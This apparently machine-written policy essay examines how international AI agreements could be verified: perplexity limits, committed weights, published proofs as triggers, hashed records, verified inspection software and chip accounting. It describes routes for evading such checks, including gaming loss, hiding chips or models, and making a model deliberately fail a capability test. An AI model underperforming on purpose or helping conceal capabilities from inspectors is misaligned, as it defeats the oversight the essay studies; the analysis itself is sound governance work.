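Limits on training don't cover abilities a model gains afterwards. Ansari suggests that a model that uses more computing when it answers might need only 10²⁴ training operations to reach a capability that would otherwise require 10²⁶. A limit on capability would avoid this gap, provided someone could measure capability.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The proposal is addressed to laboratories,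 although Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House that month includes independent audits, but it is voluntary and American, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each token, so lower is better. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens that actually came next, its perplexity would be √(2 × 8), or 4. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed the metric a week earlier and published OpenAI's own figures, even though this helped competitors.

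Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so a limit would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning. Kaplan also considers loss easy to game.

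Good evidence supports the first objection. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have held back little of the progress between the two. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models. If that held for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

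Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how a company could game such a limit by training a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give any token containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones could require auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities. Laboratories could also keep inventing better training methods while the limit held, then advance quickly when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay gains time, but they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance.

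So far, both companies have offered only their own measurements, and a rival government would want stronger evidence. Perplexity is easier to prove cryptographically than most measures of ability, because the model only has to read a fixed text once. At the speed Solberg reported for Sable, one GPU would need about six hours to produce a proof covering a million tokens for a model with 32 billion parameters. However, Sable's proofs gradually reveal the model's weights.

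Such a proof would establish the perplexity of one committed model, but the company could have deliberately weakened that model or could have a better one. OpenAI's measure would therefore need auditors with deep access. The capability tests that Anthropic has said it prefers would need them too, although Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hadn't named a specific test.

### Showing that a country has passed a threshold

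Suppose an agreement lets countries join a shared research programme once they have a model that can prove research-level theorems. A country could apply by publishing Lean proofs, and the other members could check them in hours.

The obvious way to cheat is to have mathematicians write the proofs. To rule this out, the members would need something like the earlier demonstration with committed weights and attested machines, using problems they had written themselves. Even then, they would have to trust the hardware to withstand an attack by a government.

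Publishing results can help verify an agreement only if countries want to be above the threshold. Most proposed thresholds bring inspections or restrictions, and a country that wanted to avoid them would not publish its results. A laboratory might still reveal a violation by accident if it announced a result to impress investors and its government hadn't stopped it. The government could then say that people had done the work, and the proof file alone could not disprove this. If someone published the result anonymously, other countries would know that somebody had passed the threshold but not who.

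### A trigger based on open problems

Countries could also agree in advance on a list of open problems, with a formal statement of each, and on what will happen when someone publishes a solution. For example, they might agree to double the number of inspections everywhere once proofs of any three of 20 problems have been published. They would then only have to run the proofs through several kernels, instead of agreeing on whether AI had become dangerous, which could take years.

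A laboratory could avoid setting off the trigger by keeping its proofs secret. But one laboratory's publication is enough to set it off, and competition for fame makes it less likely that all of them will stay silent. If five laboratories had the proofs and each had an independent 40% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would publish is 92%. But if the trigger would restrict all five, they would share a reason to stay silent, and the real chance could be much lower. A country that was behind might instead publish a proof its mathematicians had written, so that the new restrictions would slow the leader.

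Choosing the problems would be difficult too. If negotiators had chosen the Riemann hypothesis in July 2026 as a distant warning, trusting forecasts of a proof in the 2040s, they would have had four months to prepare. A model's proof of a famous theorem may also be weak evidence of the abilities that worry governments, such as hacking or helping someone make a weapon. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark, about OpenAI's perplexity figures, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Arguably, nobody has predicted which capabilities would accompany the solution of a given open problem either.

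A false alarm would do little harm if the trigger only led to extra inspections or an emergency meeting, so the list would be safer to use for starting talks than for imposing a ban. The agreement would still need inspectors and protection for whistleblowers, in case a laboratory solved the problems and hid it.

### Settling a disputed claim

Suppose a government says its AI system can break into well-defended computers, and offers to stop developing it in return for concessions. The other side suspects a bluff. It could set up 20 isolated computers, put a long random number on each, and publish a hash of each number. If the first government returned the numbers within a day, anyone could check them against the hashes.

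Skilled human hackers might have done the work, or the government might have bought knowledge of the flaws from someone else. This matters little if the other side cares only about the threat, but a great deal if it is paying for the AI system to be shut down. In that case, the test would have to be run on committed weights. The government making the claim also risks the other side recording the attack and learning how it works.

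Such a test is less useful when a government accuses a rival of building a forbidden model, because the rival could make the model fail. An agreement therefore could not treat failure as proof of innocence, but it could treat refusing the test as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements treat obstructing inspectors as a violation.

### Sealed records for inspectors

Laboratories may accept a rule to keep detailed records more readily than a rule to hand them over. Each laboratory could publish a weekly hash of its training logs, test results and current weights. Inspectors would later examine a random selection of these records. The laboratory could not rewrite a log after learning which ones the inspectors wanted to see.

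Random selection works well if the inspectors open enough records. If 10 of 500 weekly records were false, inspectors who opened 50 would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one false record. Opening 150 would raise the chance to about 97%.

The same hashes would help with rules about deployment. Companies often change a model between an outside test and its release. Scher and Thiergart describe how secure hardware could hash the weights both times, so that an inspector could check whether they had changed. A more detailed record could show that the released model differed from the tested one only by a small amount of further training.

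A laboratory can cheat by leaving a model out of its records, because a hash can't show that a list is complete. Inspectors would therefore have to account for the chips' time. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm how the laboratory used 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a secret run that needs a million. This accounting is less certain in practice, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that should take 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a laboratory could claim repeats that never happened and use the time for something else.

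Inspectors would also need somewhere to rerun parts of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

### Proofs about the inspectors' own software

The country under inspection may fear that the inspection software will copy its models' weights, and the inspectors may fear that the country has altered the software so that it always reports compliance. The two sides could write a specification together and require a formal proof that the program satisfies it. For example, the specification might require the program to send out only one yes-or-no answer for each test, and to send "yes" only if the model passed.

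With such a program, the answers to 1,000 tests could reveal at most 1,000 bits of information. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 6.4 trillion bits, so nobody could steal it this way.

This is the most promising use of machine-checkable results in an agreement, because nobody has to infer anything about a hidden model. A valid proof holds whether a person, a public model or the rival's most secret model wrote it, and each country can check it with proof-checking kernels written by its own programmers. Anthropic's work on 123 software libraries suggests that such proofs are becoming affordable, although it covered fairly narrow properties.

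There are still ways to cheat. The specification might leave something out, such as the time the program takes to answer, which could carry extra information. Someone might install a different program from the one in the proof. Both sides could prevent that by building the program from the same source code and confirming that the results are identical. A flaw hidden in the chip would be harder to detect. Baker and colleagues list scanning a chip to confirm that it matches its published design among the unsolved problems.

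### Why a ceiling needs inspectors

A ceiling applies to every model a country has, including secret ones. A single result from a model above the ceiling would show a violation, if inspectors could establish where it came from, just as one counterexample was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture. But a country could publish any number of more modest results, or none, and still have a forbidden model, so either would be only weak evidence of compliance.

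Inspectors could instead try to show that a country has no spare computing power for a forbidden model. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this into monitoring known sites, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible, because inspectors could shut a site down if they couldn't establish what it was doing, and because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the chips' finest details.

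Hidden chips would make an agreement hard to verify. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources and looking only for large sites, Epoch AI located 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Governments with intelligence agencies could do better but might still miss hundreds of thousands of chips. As training methods improve, a smaller hidden site will be enough to break the agreement.

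*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres as possible now. But they take a lot of labour, and inspectors can't watch every site continuously, so cameras and sensors would have to monitor the sites between visits.

To enforce a ceiling on capability, inspectors would also have to test the models they found. They could choose from the committed weights at random and try hard to bring out hidden skills, which would give far better evidence than a laboratory's own scores. But Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced model. Inspectors can measure the number of operations in a training run much more reliably, so a limit on training is easier to enforce than one on capability, though it is less closely tied to the danger.

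### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Arms control offers a precedent for testing something without learning its secrets. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for inspectors to confirm that an object due for dismantlement is a real warhead. The owner can't show them the design, so the inspectors compare the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

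A beam of neutrons passes through the object into a set of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. The owner hides this picture by secretly preloading each detector with a count that cancels it out. Suppose every detector should finish at about 5,000, and the one behind a dense part of the reference warhead would normally receive 1,200. The owner preloads that one with 3,800. If the object matches the reference, every detector finishes near 5,000 and the inspectors see a blank image. If someone has removed some metal and 1,500 neutrons get through, the total is 5,300. Random variation would typically be only about 70, so the inspectors would notice.

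The owner could try to load false counts that suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspectors wait until the counts are loaded, then choose at random which set of detectors to use on the reference and which on the object. Counts that suit a fake would give the wrong total if those detectors were used on the reference, so the owner has a 50% chance of getting caught each time and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping ten times in a row.

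The method requires a genuine warhead to use as a reference. Inspectors could get one by choosing a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, where a country would be unlikely to put a fake. The method can't find warheads that the country never declared. In later experiments, researchers tested it on metal cubes, which are very different from real weapons.

Inspectors could compare two AI models much more easily than two warheads, because identical weights have identical hashes. But copying a warhead takes rare materials and a factory, while 800 gigabytes of weights fit on one portable drive. A country could hand over a model for testing and keep an exact copy, or a stronger version, somewhere else. The warhead precedent therefore supports secure tests of models that inspectors already know about. To find unknown models, inspectors would still have to look for the chips that run them.

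### Would good evidence calm a race or speed it up?

Governments sometimes race because they overestimate their rivals. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had very few. OpenAI's sprint on the Navier–Stokes equations also began with an exaggerated rumour. Scher and Thiergart hope that testing one another's models could reassure countries that everyone is keeping to an agreement to go slowly.

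A published theorem is poorly suited to giving this kind of reassurance. The satellite photographs calmed people because they put an upper limit on how many missiles there could be. A theorem can confirm fears about what an AI model can do, but it can't relieve them because it doesn't show the limit of the model's abilities.

Even accurate information can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most left over wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. In the model, the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's ability, higher when each knows only its own, and highest when they all know everyone's.

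The case of two teams shows why. Suppose their abilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both abilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, because otherwise the other team could win by taking no precautions. A lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8 and reduces the risk to 20%, but a lead of 0.1 raises it to 90%. The average lead is one third, so the average risk is 67%. Information makes the race safer only when the lead is more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

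Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied a model in which the team that is ahead doesn't always win. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide them. Here too, learning about a rival has opposite effects. Teams that discover they are nearly level take more risks, while a team that discovers it is far ahead can be careful.

Unlike the teams in these theoretical models, real governments can negotiate, punish one another and change their minds halfway through, and they may not see a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. But the theoretical models are still a good reason not to assume that more openness is always safer. If two governments learned that their AI models were as close as Anthropic's and OpenAI's seemed to be on VP ≠ VNP, each might decide that slowing down was too risky.

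To try to keep the benefit and avoid the harm, inspectors under an agreement could examine both countries' results confidentially and make an announcement only if one country was far ahead. But if they announced nothing, both countries would know the race was close.
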